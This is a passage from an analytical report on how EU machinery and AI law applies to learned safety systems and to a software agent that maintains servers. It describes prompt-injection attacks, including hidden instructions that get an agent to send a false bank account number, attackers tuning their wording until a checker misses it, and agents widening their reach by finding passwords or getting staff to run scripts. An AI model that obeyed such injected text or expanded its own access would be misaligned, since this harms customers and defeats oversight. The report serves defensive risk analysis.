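
All of these rates are averages over some collection of inputs, but an attacker does not draw from that collection. Someone who wants the agent to send customers a false bank account number can word the hidden instruction in many ways and keep whichever version gets through.

If a checker misses 1% of such attempts and each try is independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 tries and a 95% chance after 300. A tester also needs 300 trials, all without a miss, to claim a miss rate below 1%. Real attackers should need fewer tries, because they can learn from each rejection and, if the checker is a public model, practise on their own copy. Once a version works, they can send it to every company that uses the same checker. The checker will miss that text close to 100% of the time, even though its measured miss rate is still 1%.

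A second checker helps less against attacks than against accidents. Both checkers read the same message, so an attacker can write it to deceive both, making the message a common cause of failure. The attacker doesn't need an obvious trick, because deep networks are, according to TR 5469, extremely sensitive to small disturbances that look random to a person.

Machine safety standards largely leave intentional faults to other standards. Klüver and colleagues distinguish accidental faults, which functional safety standards address, from intentional ones, which fall under cybersecurity standards such as the IEC 62443 series. A performance level of e for the gate therefore applies only if nobody is trying to defeat the controller.

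The shop can hire people to attack its checkers and should fix what they find. If they find nothing, the shop still has no figure comparable to 3/n, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. The shop can also slow an attacker's search by blocking a sender after a few rejected attempts. But no wording of a request can change the restricted database account's permissions, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the database software or steal another account.

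## Behaviour that changes after approval

A measured failure rate applies only to the version that the maker tested. Gate switches of the same model wear out in much the same way, but retraining a person detector may give it new blind spots. The Machinery Regulation limits how a machine may change itself, requires makers to protect safety-critical software from tampering, and treats a company that substantially alters a machine as its new manufacturer.

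### What a machine may learn

One rule in section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers every machine, whether or not it learns. The maker sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the machine's learning phase.

Suppose the detector beside the press lets operators label a stop as a false alarm and retrains itself on those labels. Operators who have to clear a jam every hour may label real detections as false alarms, because each stop slows them down. After a few weeks, the detector no longer reacts to people kneeling by the stack. The operators have changed a rule without opening a settings menu, and the engineering firm should have made that impossible.

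Three more duties apply if a machine has self-evolving behaviour and its maker designed it to operate with varying levels of autonomy. First, the control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the robot arm, the movement space is a volume in the cell that position sensors can check. The task is a separate limit. If the path planner learned to free a stuck blank by ramming it with the gripper, the arm would stay inside its movement space but act beyond its task.

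Second, the machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software. Third, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety". The Regulation does not explain what a correction involves. At a minimum, a technician should be able to restore an earlier version of the planner. This takes preparation, because an earlier version may steer the arm into a feed table that the factory installed after the firm trained that version.

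Annex III also requires makers, where relevant, to design such machines to communicate what they are going to do and why. This would help a technician who is used to the arm's old routes. For example, the cell could project the next route onto the floor.

### Records for one year and for five

The decision data must remain available for one year after the machine collects it. A second log records interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must run for five years after the upload. Both records serve only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.

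The difference matters if an authority investigates an injury eighteen months later, because the firm can still prove which version of the detector was running but may already have deleted the record of its decisions. The five-year rule also gives no starting date for an intervention that involves no upload, because the period runs from the upload.

The Regulation does not specify how much detail a decision record needs. A detector that examines thirty images a second makes about 946 million decisions in a year of continuous operation. A hundred bytes per decision is enough to record the time, the result and the software version, and adds up to about 95 gigabytes. Keeping every image at 200 kilobytes would take about 190 terabytes. If the firm saved images only when the detector stops the arm, it would have no picture of a person the detector missed. It could capture some of those cases by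 also saving the last minute of images whenever any other safeguard trips or someone presses the emergency stop.

### Protection against corruption

In section 1.1.9, corruption covers accidental damage to software as well as deliberate tampering. The maker must identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence when anyone changes its software or configuration, with or without permission. A similar duty applies to hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a network port.

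The word "data" is important for learned systems because a neural network's parameters are a file of numbers, and changing that file can disable a detector as effectively as changing its program. The images for the next retraining arguably belong in the same category, since whoever controls them can influence what the detector will ignore.

According to IBF Solutions, the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed a guidance chapter on these rules on 5 November 2026. The chapter covers section 1.1.9 and two points of section 1.2.1, on outside influences and the five-year log. It does not cover the ban on hazardous changes during learning or the duties for self-evolving machines.

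The technical detail is to come from a new standard, EN 50742. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication, and the standards bodies hoped for a citation in the Official Journal before January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was still in its last vote on 5 October. Several position papers had asked for these requirements to be delayed to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission did not foresee a delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B".

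Under the draft, the firm first lists the parts of the control system that would disable a safety function if corrupted. It then uses the machine's exposure, a possible attacker's abilities and the time available to estimate how likely an attack is. Finally, it considers this likelihood together with the severity of the possible injury and gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for attacks that are highly probable or almost certain. A press cell with a remote maintenance connection would therefore usually need more protection than the same cell without one. Makers may instead follow the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity.

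The measures include switching off unused network services, authenticating anyone who changes a safety limit, and starting only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. If the safety controller detects that data have been altered, it must bring the machine to a safe state. Outsiders must be able to read the logs, so a manufacturer that stores them in a binary format must document the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where digital recording is not reasonably possible, a physical trace such as a broken seal is enough.

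Signatures suit planned retraining, because the firm can test each new version of the detector before signing it. They do not suit a network that adjusts its own parameters on site, because nobody at the firm has seen the resulting values. The firm could sign the learning program and its limits, but the signature would only prove that the learning took place as designed.

The draft comes from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. The standards retailer iTeh's catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives its scope and includes a note that the standard "does not cover the safety of control systems in machinery", so it excludes a learned function that goes wrong without tampering. For makers who want a test now, DGUV Test's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026) sets out principles for examining protection against corruption as one part of a type-examination. DGUV Test awards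 no mark for passing this part, because the principles contain only the Regulation's minimum requirements.

### When a change creates a new manufacturer

These rules bind the original maker. But a factory may use a machine for twenty years and alter it many times, and at some point the maker can no longer answer for it. Article 3(16) sets that point with the concept of substantial modification. A change qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

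- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

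Whoever carries out such a modification counts as the manufacturer. They must assess the machine's conformity again and declare it on their sole responsibility. If the risk assessment demonstrates that the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly, the duties cover only that machine. Private individuals who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a stricter test and count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that *might* affect its compliance.

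A planned update does not count as a substantial modification, because the original manufacturer is still responsible for it. The Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and the manufacturer has to keep the declaration of conformity up to date.

This could tempt a maker to write in the technical file that it may update the software at any time, so that every later update counts as planned. The definition does not forbid this, since it never specifies how precise a plan must be. The risk assessment is more likely to prevent it, because it must cover the hazards that arise from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine, and nobody can assess a change if the plan gives no details about it.

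The fourth condition fits software badly. If a factory replaces the detector's software with a version that misses more people, the risk increases, but the obvious remedy is to reinstall the old version, which adds no guard. On a literal reading, the factory might therefore have made the cell much more dangerous without becoming its manufacturer. A subgroup is working on substantial modification for the Commission's guide, but the four chapters published by November do not cover it.

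### Retraining the planner and replacing the gripper

Suppose the engineering firm plans to retrain the path planner every month on the previous month's jams. The technical file limits the arm to the same volume and to speeds below 2 metres per second, and the safety controller enforces both limits whatever path the planner generates. Each new version must complete a set of simulated shifts without causing more jams than the previous version, because with more jams people would open the gate more often. A technician installs the new version while the cell is empty and keeps the old one.

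The firm foresaw this change, so it is not a substantial modification, and the firm remains the manufacturer. If a new route makes the arm drop a blank on someone, the firm cannot argue that the machine has become a different product since the sale.

Monthly retraining of the *person detector* would need tighter bounds, because it changes the safety function itself. The plan should limit the error rate for each posture and place, not just the average. For example, the old version might miss people in 10 of 10,000 test images, all of them kneeling, while the new version misses people in 6, all of them standing next to the press. The new version would be more dangerous even though its average error rate is lower.

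In the second case, the factory wants to process larger sheets, so it buys a stronger gripper and new vision software that finds the edges of the blanks. Neither is in the firm's manual. With the heavier load, the arm takes 0.7 seconds to stop instead of 0.5, so the gate should be 1,600 × 0.7 = 1,120 millimetres from the nearest moving part. The longer blanks also reach 300 millimetres closer to the gate, which leaves only 500 of the original 800.

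The factory has increased a risk in a way the maker did not plan. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on the remedy. If the factory has room to move the fence and gate 620 millimetres outwards, the safety control system stays as it is, and the change is probably not a substantial modification. If there is no room, the factory needs guard locking, which keeps the gate shut until the arm is still. That requires new logic in the safety controller, so whoever does the work, the factory or the contractor, becomes the manufacturer. The factory would also become the manufacturer if the heavier blanks could tip the arm and its base needed stronger anchoring.

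The vision software makes no difference as long as it only finds blanks. If the factory also used it to detect people and stop the arm, the factory would be adding a protective device to the safety control system and might have to involve a notified body.

### Five ways the server agent can change

The online shop assembled its server agent for its own use, which under machinery law would make it the manufacturer. The agent can change much more often than a press cell, sometimes without anyone at the shop acting. The same kind of change can fall into different categories, depending on who makes it and whether the shop has assessed it.

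| Change | Planned evolution | Substantial modification | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Shop switches after the tests in its plan | New behaviour requires new rules in the gateway | Someone redirects the agent to a different model |
| New tool | Shop assessed the tool in advance | Tool creates a hazard that no existing rule covers | Someone alters what an approved tool does |
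| Edited instructions | New maintenance times in a fixed template | Removing a restriction makes a new block necessary | An outsider or the agent edits the file |
| Accumulated memory | Notes on facts, with an expiry date | Shop starts treating notes as permission to act | A false note gets in from an outsider's message |
| Text that enters during work | Ordinary support request | Does not apply | Request contains hidden instructions |

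A new tool is most like the new gripper. If the shop gives its agent a tool that issues refunds, the agent can now pay out money. The gateway that checks its commands has no rule for refunds, so the shop has to write one. This closely matches the fourth condition in Article 3(16), since a new hazard requires a new guard and a change to the control system. A tool that only reads disk temperatures would not match that condition. The shop must also examine each new tool together with every old one, which means ten new pairs for an eleventh tool, because two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

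Changes of model are harder to judge because the tools and permissions may stay the same. Many developers offer both a fixed version and a name that always points to their newest model. If the shop uses that name, the agent's behaviour may change overnight although nobody at the shop has changed anything. The shop knows that such updates will come but not what they will do, so it can hardly call them planned. It should choose the fixed version and decide when to switch. It also needs a tested substitute, since a developer can withdraw a model at short notice, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June 2026.

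The contrast between Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 and those of Hu and colleagues for an earlier Claude model suggests that behaviour can shift considerably between versions. The two studies used different set-ups, so they do not measure the size of the change. The newer model seemed less likely to copy cheats, but the next change may not be an improvement.

A short test can miss a change for the worse. Suppose the current version deletes the wrong files in 1 of 1,000 clean-ups and the new one in 3 of 1,000. In a trial of 300 clean-ups, the new version has a 41% chance of making no mistakes. In a trial of 1,000, that chance falls to 5%, but the current version would also make at least one mistake 63% of the time. The shop therefore has to run both versions on the same large set of tasks and compare the counts.

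Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes influence what they do later. In March, an agent might note that a certain directory contains only old copies and is safe to delete. In May, an administrator starts using the directory for live data. The model's parameters have not changed, but a rule the agent made for itself has become hazardous, which section 1.2.1 forbids. An agent with a memory learns in use, so it arguably counts as self-evolving even for those who would exclude models with frozen parameters.

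The shop can let notes expire after thirty days and require the agent to check the current state before it deletes anything. It can also keep dated copies of the memory and restore an earlier one if a note turns out to be wrong. But later notes may build on the wrong one, so the shop may lose weeks of useful notes when it restores a copy from before the error.

For all these changes, the shop needs a record of the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory each agent had at a given moment. Product security law already uses something similar. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) explain that a software bill of materials, a list of the software in a product, makes it possible to report automatically which products contain a part with a known vulnerability. If researchers discovered a weakness in one model version, the shop could look up which of its agents used that version and since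 when.

### Prompt injection as corruption through data

Hidden instructions in a support request are an example of what security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker does not have to break into anything or change any of the shop's files.

A conventional machine keeps its program separate from the data it processes. An oddly shaped blank may confuse the robot arm, but the controller will never run the blank as code. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a customer's message as one sequence of text, and only its training makes it weigh them differently. The closest parallel in the press cell is a printed pattern that makes a learned detector overlook the person wearing it.

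Most of the measures in EN 50742 would not stop such an attack. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but the harmful support request may come unaltered from a real customer account, through the proper channel. Section 1.1.9 still helps protect the more permanent parts of the agent. The shop can sign the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and keep unchecked outside text out of its memory.

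Success rates vary widely with the model and the route. The risks planted in the AgentS4D tests took effect most often when they came from long-term memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the false stop requests that Fable 5 almost always ignored. A request to stop is mild, and a model might react differently to an instruction to send out bank details. Still, a shop that switched models to save money could make its agent far easier to manipulate without changing anything else.

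A more dependable measure is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the support requests, with no access to anything else. It can pass on only a server name from a fixed list and one of twenty fault codes. The agent with shell access sees these two entries and never the customer's words. An attacker could still cause a needless restart, but could not dictate an email. However, the agent can no longer help with a problem that fits none of the twenty codes.

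Evidence of an intervention is also harder to record for an agent than for a machine. The law is written for interventions that are distinct events, such as uploads. With prompt injection, any incoming message could be an intervention, and the shop may not find out which one was until much later. The shop would have to store every text the agent read and the commands that followed. That log would contain a lot of customers' personal data, which the shop has good reasons not to keep for five years.

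### A task and movement space for software

An agent's closest equivalent to a movement space is the list of servers, accounts and mailboxes that the shop set as limits in its risk assessment. Unlike a robot arm, an agent can expand its own space, for instance by finding a password.

A realistic description of the agent's movement space would also include everyone who routinely does what the agent asks. A robot arm cannot ask the operator to open the gate, but the agent can email an administrator and ask them to run a script. If the administrator runs it without reading it, the agent has acted with the administrator's permissions. The shop would therefore have to tell these people to check the agent's requests as they would a stranger's.

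The task needs its own definition, because the agent can do great harm within its space. "Clear full disks" is too vague for a program to enforce. A usable definition would name an operation, an object and a condition, such as deleting files older than thirty days from five listed directories when a disk is more than 90% full. The gateway can check each part. Anything else the agent proposes is outside the task, even if it is sensible.

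This works for routine maintenance, which is mostly repeated jobs. Nobody can list the steps for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault beforehand, so the shop could instead define that task by what the agent may not change, and give it broad read access while it looks for the cause. A person would then need to approve the repair.

### Approving changes in advance

The Machinery Regulation lets makers plan changes but has no procedure for approving the plan separately. The AI Act is somewhat more specific about high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes to them do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first conformity assessment.

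The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further with medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

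The plan's main advantage over the Machinery Regulation's "foreseen or planned" wording is that the manufacturer must commit to tests and acceptance criteria before it knows the results. It cannot loosen those criteria when a new version turns out slightly worse. Someone outside the company also reads the plan, whereas most machine makers assess their own machines.

The shop could write a similar plan for new model versions. Each version would first work through 1,000 recorded clean-ups alongside its predecessor, then run for a week on a copy of the system with invented customers, then manage a single server. The plan would set in advance how many errors of each kind are acceptable and who can order a return to the old version.

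Such a plan is weaker for a language model than for many medical devices. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images does the same job after retraining, so its developers know what to measure. A new language model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, including getting around a restriction that used to hold. The recorded clean-ups would not reveal this, because they test only the old job. The shop would also have to repeat its attacks on the isolation and the gateway with every new version.

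## How machines with learning safety functions are certified

A retraining plan or a measured failure rate has little legal weight until someone checks it against the essential requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this check. Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation determines when a third party must take part. Annexes VI to X, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, describe the procedures, which EU law calls modules and identifies by letter.

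### Choosing a procedure

If Annex I does not list a product, its maker uses module A (internal production control). The maker does the whole assessment itself and must ensure that the product it builds matches the technical file. An engineering firm uses this module for a press cell if it protects the cell with a fence and a light curtain of its own making.

Makers of Part A products, which include self-evolving safety systems, cannot use Module A and must choose one of the other procedures in this table.

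| Procedure | What the notified body does | Example it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Module A: internal production control | Nothing | Press cell with conventional safeguards |
| Modules B and C: type-examination, then production control | Examines the design and a specimen | Camera unit that a sensor company sells by the thousand |
| Module H: full quality assurance | Approves and audits the maker's quality system | Company with many models or frequent new versions |
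| Module G: unit verification | Tests the individual product | Detector that the engineering firm trains for one cell |

Makers of Part B products, such as separately sold light curtains, can use any of the four, but they may use module A only if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) ends the list of standards under the old Directive on 20 January 2027. If the first list under the Regulation is late, or omits a standard, a company that used to assess its own light curtains will need a notified body to assess the same curtains.

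In April 2025, the chairman of a standards committee asked the European Commission whether makers would be exempt from outside assessment if standards came too late, according to the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The Commission replied that makers could not legally avoid the assessment and that it hoped the standards would be ready.

### What the maker submits

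Suppose the sensor company's camera unit uses a frozen network to recognise people and stops the robot arm when someone comes near. The company is not sure whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving, so it has the unit examined as a precaution. It applies to one notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to any other. It submits the technical file and gives the body access to a unit representative of the planned production.

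Annex IV lists what the file must contain, starting with a description of the product and its intended use. The company might state, for example, that the unit detects adults who stand, walk or kneel within six metres in normal factory lighting. The risk assessment must list the protective measure for each applicable requirement and, where appropriate, the remaining risks. The company also supplies drawings, circuit diagrams, test results, the instructions for use and a list of the standards it followed.

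One entry, particularly important for learned systems, applies if sensor data control safety-related operations. The file must then describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limitations and the processes for data, development, testing and validation. The sensor company would have to explain where its training images came from, who labelled them, how it kept the test images separate, and how often the detector missed people in each posture. But the entry requires only a description, so the company could comply without providing any images, and a body that wants to look for wrong labels has to request the images itself.

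The entry on source code is less useful here. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and a network's parameters don't fit that definition. The readable part of the program shows how the camera passes an image to the network, but very little about what the network has learned. The entry also refers to requests from national authorities, so it is unclear whether a notified body could insist on seeing the code.

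A firm that chooses unit verification may have to disclose less. The file must still allow the body to assess the product, but its minimum contents under that procedure do not include the description of data and testing. This seems backwards, since a detector trained for a single press cell has probably had less testing than one that a company sells by the thousand.

### What the notified body checks

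The body reads the file to judge whether the design is adequate, and checks that the specimen matches the design. It then identifies which parts of the design follow harmonised standards. It tests whether the company applied the standards correctly in those parts, and whether the company's own solutions meet the essential requirements in the rest.

The camera's power supply and the relays that stop the arm may well follow existing standards. No harmonised standard exists yet for the network, so the body has to decide what evidence would be convincing. It might stage 3,000 approaches by people of different heights, in different clothes and postures. If the detector misses none of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean several misses a year in a busy factory.

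A notified body cannot stage millions of approaches, so it has to rely partly on the company's own tests and on how the rest of the unit limits the consequences of a missed detection. Another body might choose different tests and reach a different verdict on the same detector. To limit such differences, the Regulation requires the bodies to take part in a coordination group and follow its documents as general guidance.

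### What the certificate covers

If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The certificate identifies the type, lists the standards and other specifications the company used, and can include conditions. It covers the design, and under module C the company itself ensures that each unit leaving the factory matches the type.

The certificate also doesn't cover the press cell. A certified camera can still fail to protect people if the engineering firm mounts it where it detects them too late for the arm to stop. The firm remains responsible for the camera's position and the stopping time, and assesses them under module A. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), common guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, confirm that the same division applies to a detector the firm builds into its own cell.

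A factory that buys the camera may see the certificate but not the reasons behind it. The certifying body records its checks in an evaluation report, which it may release to customers only if the camera's maker agrees. A buyer who wants to know whether anyone tested the detector on kneeling people therefore depends on the maker's willingness to share the report.

Type-examination fits learned systems worst when they are retrained. The company must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect conformity, and each one needs additional approval. This applies even to planned changes, so a company still needs approval for them when its retraining plan avoids a substantial modification. A company that retrains every month could need 60 additions to its certificate in five years.

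Full quality assurance is more flexible. The body approves the company's methods for design, testing and production, reads the technical file for one model in each category, and visits the premises. It then audits the company periodically and can arrive unannounced to test products. The company must report intended changes to the quality system. If that system already specifies how to collect images, retrain, test and release a new version, each version can probably go on sale without separate approval. This makes monthly retraining practical, but it also gives a company with a fast-changing detector good reason to choose the procedure in which no outsider examines each version.

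A certificate can also become outdated while the product stays the same. The body must follow the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge requires further investigation. For example, if researchers found a pattern on clothing that hid people from this kind of network, the body would have to consider whether the type still met the requirements. If it withdrew the certificate, the company would have to stop selling the unit. Cameras already in factories would stay there unless the company or a market surveillance authority acted.

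### Who examines the examiners

A member state designates notified bodies after its notifying authority has assessed them. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object to a body that has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it does not have one. A body may not design, sell, use or maintain the products it assesses, or advise on them as a consultant. Its top managers' pay may not depend on the number or results of its assessments.

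Even so, the maker chooses the body and pays its fees, and a body known for refusing certificates could lose customers. The Regulation reduces this danger by requiring each body to tell the others about its refusals, so a rejected maker cannot easily start again with another body. The Commission must also investigate doubts about a body's competence and can ask the member state to withdraw the designation.

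Few bodies seem to be designated for learned safety systems, judging by the Danish Technological Institute's advertising and the shortage that Zoder reported. *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (Machinery Market, 2025) announced that TÜV Rheinland, a much larger certifier, had been recognised under the new Regulation. But each designation names the kinds of product it covers, so recognition under the Regulation doesn't by itself show that a body may examine a learned detector.

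An outsider also cannot easily find out whether any body has issued a certificate for such a system. Bodies report their certificates to the national authority, and the Commission and member states can request copies, but the Regulation does not require anyone to publish them. No maker can use a certificate before 20 January 2027. A body may decide earlier, but according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the certificate's five-year validity period starts on the date of issue, so a certificate issued on 1 July 2026 would be unusable for more than six months of that period.

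The rules are less clear about what examiners must know about machine learning. In November 2025, the Commission's expert group endorsed guidance under which a machinery body that examines these systems must meet some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies, without becoming a full AI notified body. The July 2026 amendment removed the legal basis for that guidance, because those parts of the AI Act no longer apply to machinery. Only the Machinery Regulation's general requirement for sound technical training and experience with the technology in question remains.

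### The missing standards

In January 2025, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write new standards for the Regulation and revise the old ones. The request, M/605, has 80 entries, ranging from robots to sewing machines. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) ask for specific provisions on machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, and on machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving systems that use machine learning. The entry for robots also mentions learned safety functions.

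The priority standards were due by 20 January 2026, a year before the Regulation applies. Follow-up work may continue until 20 January 2034, and the request expires a year after that.

Several conditions in the request make the work on learned systems harder. One is that standards may not "define any legally relevant terms" that the Regulation leaves undefined. The committees therefore cannot define "self-evolving", even though they have to write standards for self-evolving machines. They can only describe the products a standard covers and leave others to decide whether those products belong in Part A.

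The request also bars standards from making conformity depend on organisational requirements, such as a management system. This is sensible for a fence or a gate switch, because an engineer can measure the finished product, but much of the evidence for a learned detector concerns how the company collected its data and decided to release a version. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) says standards should include test methods or equivalent approaches that others can verify and reproduce. A committee could specify a set of test images and a maximum miss rate, but a company that knew the images could train its network to pass.

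Standards must also aim for equal performance across the Union's population, whatever a person's gender, age or height, and must rest on recent, representative data. This could improve detectors considerably, because one that reliably recognised tall men but often missed short women would fail the standard even if its average miss rate was low.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, but their rapporteur told the expert group in April 2025 that no machinery committee seemed to be working specifically on AI. The rapporteur suggested this might be because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. The lack of standards may be one reason so few do, since a maker without a standard to follow has to persuade a notified body from first principles that its system is safe.

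A copyright dispute caused further delay. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's minutes, CEN and CENELEC then stopped offering any standards for citation in the Official Journal. They resumed in October 2024 with purely European standards, but the problem remained for those based on ISO and IEC texts, which include most general machine safety standards.

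The Commission has since begun to cite standards again. Its September 2026 decision includes the new editions of the standards on industrial robots, interlocks and the positioning of safeguards. But it cites them under the old Directive, so they will need a new citation to be useful after 20 January 2027. The first list under the Regulation should consist largely of standards from the old list, so it is unlikely to help the sensor company with its network.

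### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Until July 2026, the sensor company also had to expect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to apply directly to its detector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. Makers of high-risk products under Section A must follow both the product law and the AI Act. Under Section B, hardly any of the AI Act applies directly, and its requirements apply through the product law instead.

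The Commission must now write requirements for high-risk AI systems into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. The Commission will add them through delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block, normally within two months, but cannot amend. The consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation from 29 May 2026 contains none of this, so manufacturers have to read the amendment alongside it.

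M/605 is a poor basis for standards on these new requirements, since a standard on quality management would conflict with the ban on management-system requirements. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate standardisation request for AI-enabled machinery is planned. Until machinery standards on AI exist, a maker that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act gets a presumption of conformity with Annex III as regards high-risk AI systems. This presumption is of limited help because the AI requirements it is meant to cover are not yet in Annex III, and the amendment itself cites the late arrival of AI Act standards as a reason for postponing that Act's rules.

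The amendment also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The system's provider determines this purpose. Recital 7 excludes systems that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience.

This narrows the definition less than the recital suggests. A component still counts if its failure endangers people or property, and a recital can help interpret the definition but cannot remove part of it. The learned path planner on the press cell could therefore still be a safety component under the AI Act, even though its maker would call it automation.

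The classification of a system still matters for machinery, because the new requirements in Annex III will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A safety component counts as high-risk under that article only if the product requires third-party assessment. Whether "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks is unresolved. If it does, a frozen detector that the engineering firm builds into its own cell would need no such assessment, and the new AI requirements would not apply to it either.

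### Arguments for and against the move

Parliament and the Council justify the move in recital 42 by arguing that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that the specific nature of machinery calls for a simpler framework within its own sector. With a single set of requirements, the sensor company would not have to work out which law's version of "risk assessment" or "safety component" applies to each document. A notified body that knows presses and robots could also judge the AI as part of the safety function.

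The duplication was probably smaller than the phrase "double regulation" suggests. The AI Act already allowed companies to fit its risk and quality management into the systems they had for other laws, and a maker could cover several EU laws in one declaration of conformity. However, according to the April 2025 minutes, when Ireland asked whether a machine would need two different notified bodies, the Commission could not yet give a definite answer.

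KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Ståhl and Romani argued that simplification must not weaken worker protection. One worry is that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 but its AI requirements may not apply until August 2028, which would leave a gap.

For about eighteen months, a learned detector will therefore have to meet only the general requirements of Annex III and the few on self-evolving behaviour, though it must still pass an outside examination if it belongs in Part A. Most of this gap in specific AI rules comes from a different part of the amendment, which postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, no specific AI rules would have applied to the detector until then.

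The objection that protection will weaken is harder to dismiss. The Commission has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but it can add only health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The articles it must reflect concern the companies that make AI systems and do not include the separate duties of organisations that *use* high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. National workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it varies between countries and may not mention AI. How much protection is lost will depend on delegated acts that the Commission still had more than eighteen months to write when the amendment appeared.

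### Whether certification prevents accidents

The strongest evidence of failure comes from machines already in use. In the German accident insurers' first survey, most of the machines with defeated safeguards carried the CE marking. A notified body can check that a guard is hard to bypass, but it isn't present when production falls behind and workers have a reason to bypass it. The survey doesn't show that the rules made no difference, since nobody knows how many safeguards people would have defeated on machines built without those rules.

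Harmonised standards can be wrong too, and correcting them is slow. Germany objected to a 2014 standard for household shredders and chippers, and the Commission notified the objection in September 2023. By April 2025, the Commission had decided to keep the standard on the list but restrict it because of the risk of ejected objects. In the meantime, a shredder that followed the standard kept its presumption of conformity. A study for the Commission screened around 300 standards and found that most were not based on up-to-date measurements of the human body, which matter for details such as finger-sized openings and the reach of an arm.

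Accident data are supposed to reveal such problems. By 20 July 2025, and every five years after, member states have to report accidents, serious close calls and defects for each category in Annex I, and for other categories that worry them. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes to the list. The next reports are due in July 2030, when the Regulation will have applied for only three and a half years. Those reports may cover very few learned safety systems, so a low number of accidents could simply mean that factories had bought few such systems.

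It is hard to infer causes even from good accident figures. If injuries on presses fall by a fifth over ten years, better guards may be the reason, but factories may also have moved work abroad, trained their operators better or replaced them with robots. A count of injuries means little without the number of presses in use and the hours people spend near them. Machines also last for decades, so many injuries in a given year happen on equipment that went on sale under earlier rules. And because the Regulation starts to apply throughout the Union on the same day, there are no member states without it to compare against.

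Inspection results have a different bias, because authorities naturally look for products they already suspect. National authorities planned joint campaigns on scissor lifts, circular saws, chainsaws and handheld lasers. If inspectors found faults in 80 of 200 saws, the 40% rate would apply only to the saws they chose, not to all saws on the market. A higher rate the next year might mean that makers had become careless or inspectors better at choosing. The rate also needs breaking down by type of fault, because a missing address on a label and a blade that keeps turning with the guard open can both count as non-compliance.

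The rules on learning systems arose from concern about potential risks, not from accident figures of this kind. When it prepared the Regulation, the Commission pointed to risks from robots that work beside people, connected machines, software updates and machine learning. Such risks are a reasonable basis for caution about a new technology, but they don't show whether an outside examination will catch the failures that matter.

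A better test may come if the Commission ever moves learned safety systems from Part A to Part B. Makers who followed harmonised standards could then assess their own detectors, and researchers could compare missed detections per thousand installed units before and after the change. The researchers would need figures on near misses as well as injuries, since a detector failure does not appear in accident statistics if nobody is in the way of the arm.

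## Whether certification could cover software agents

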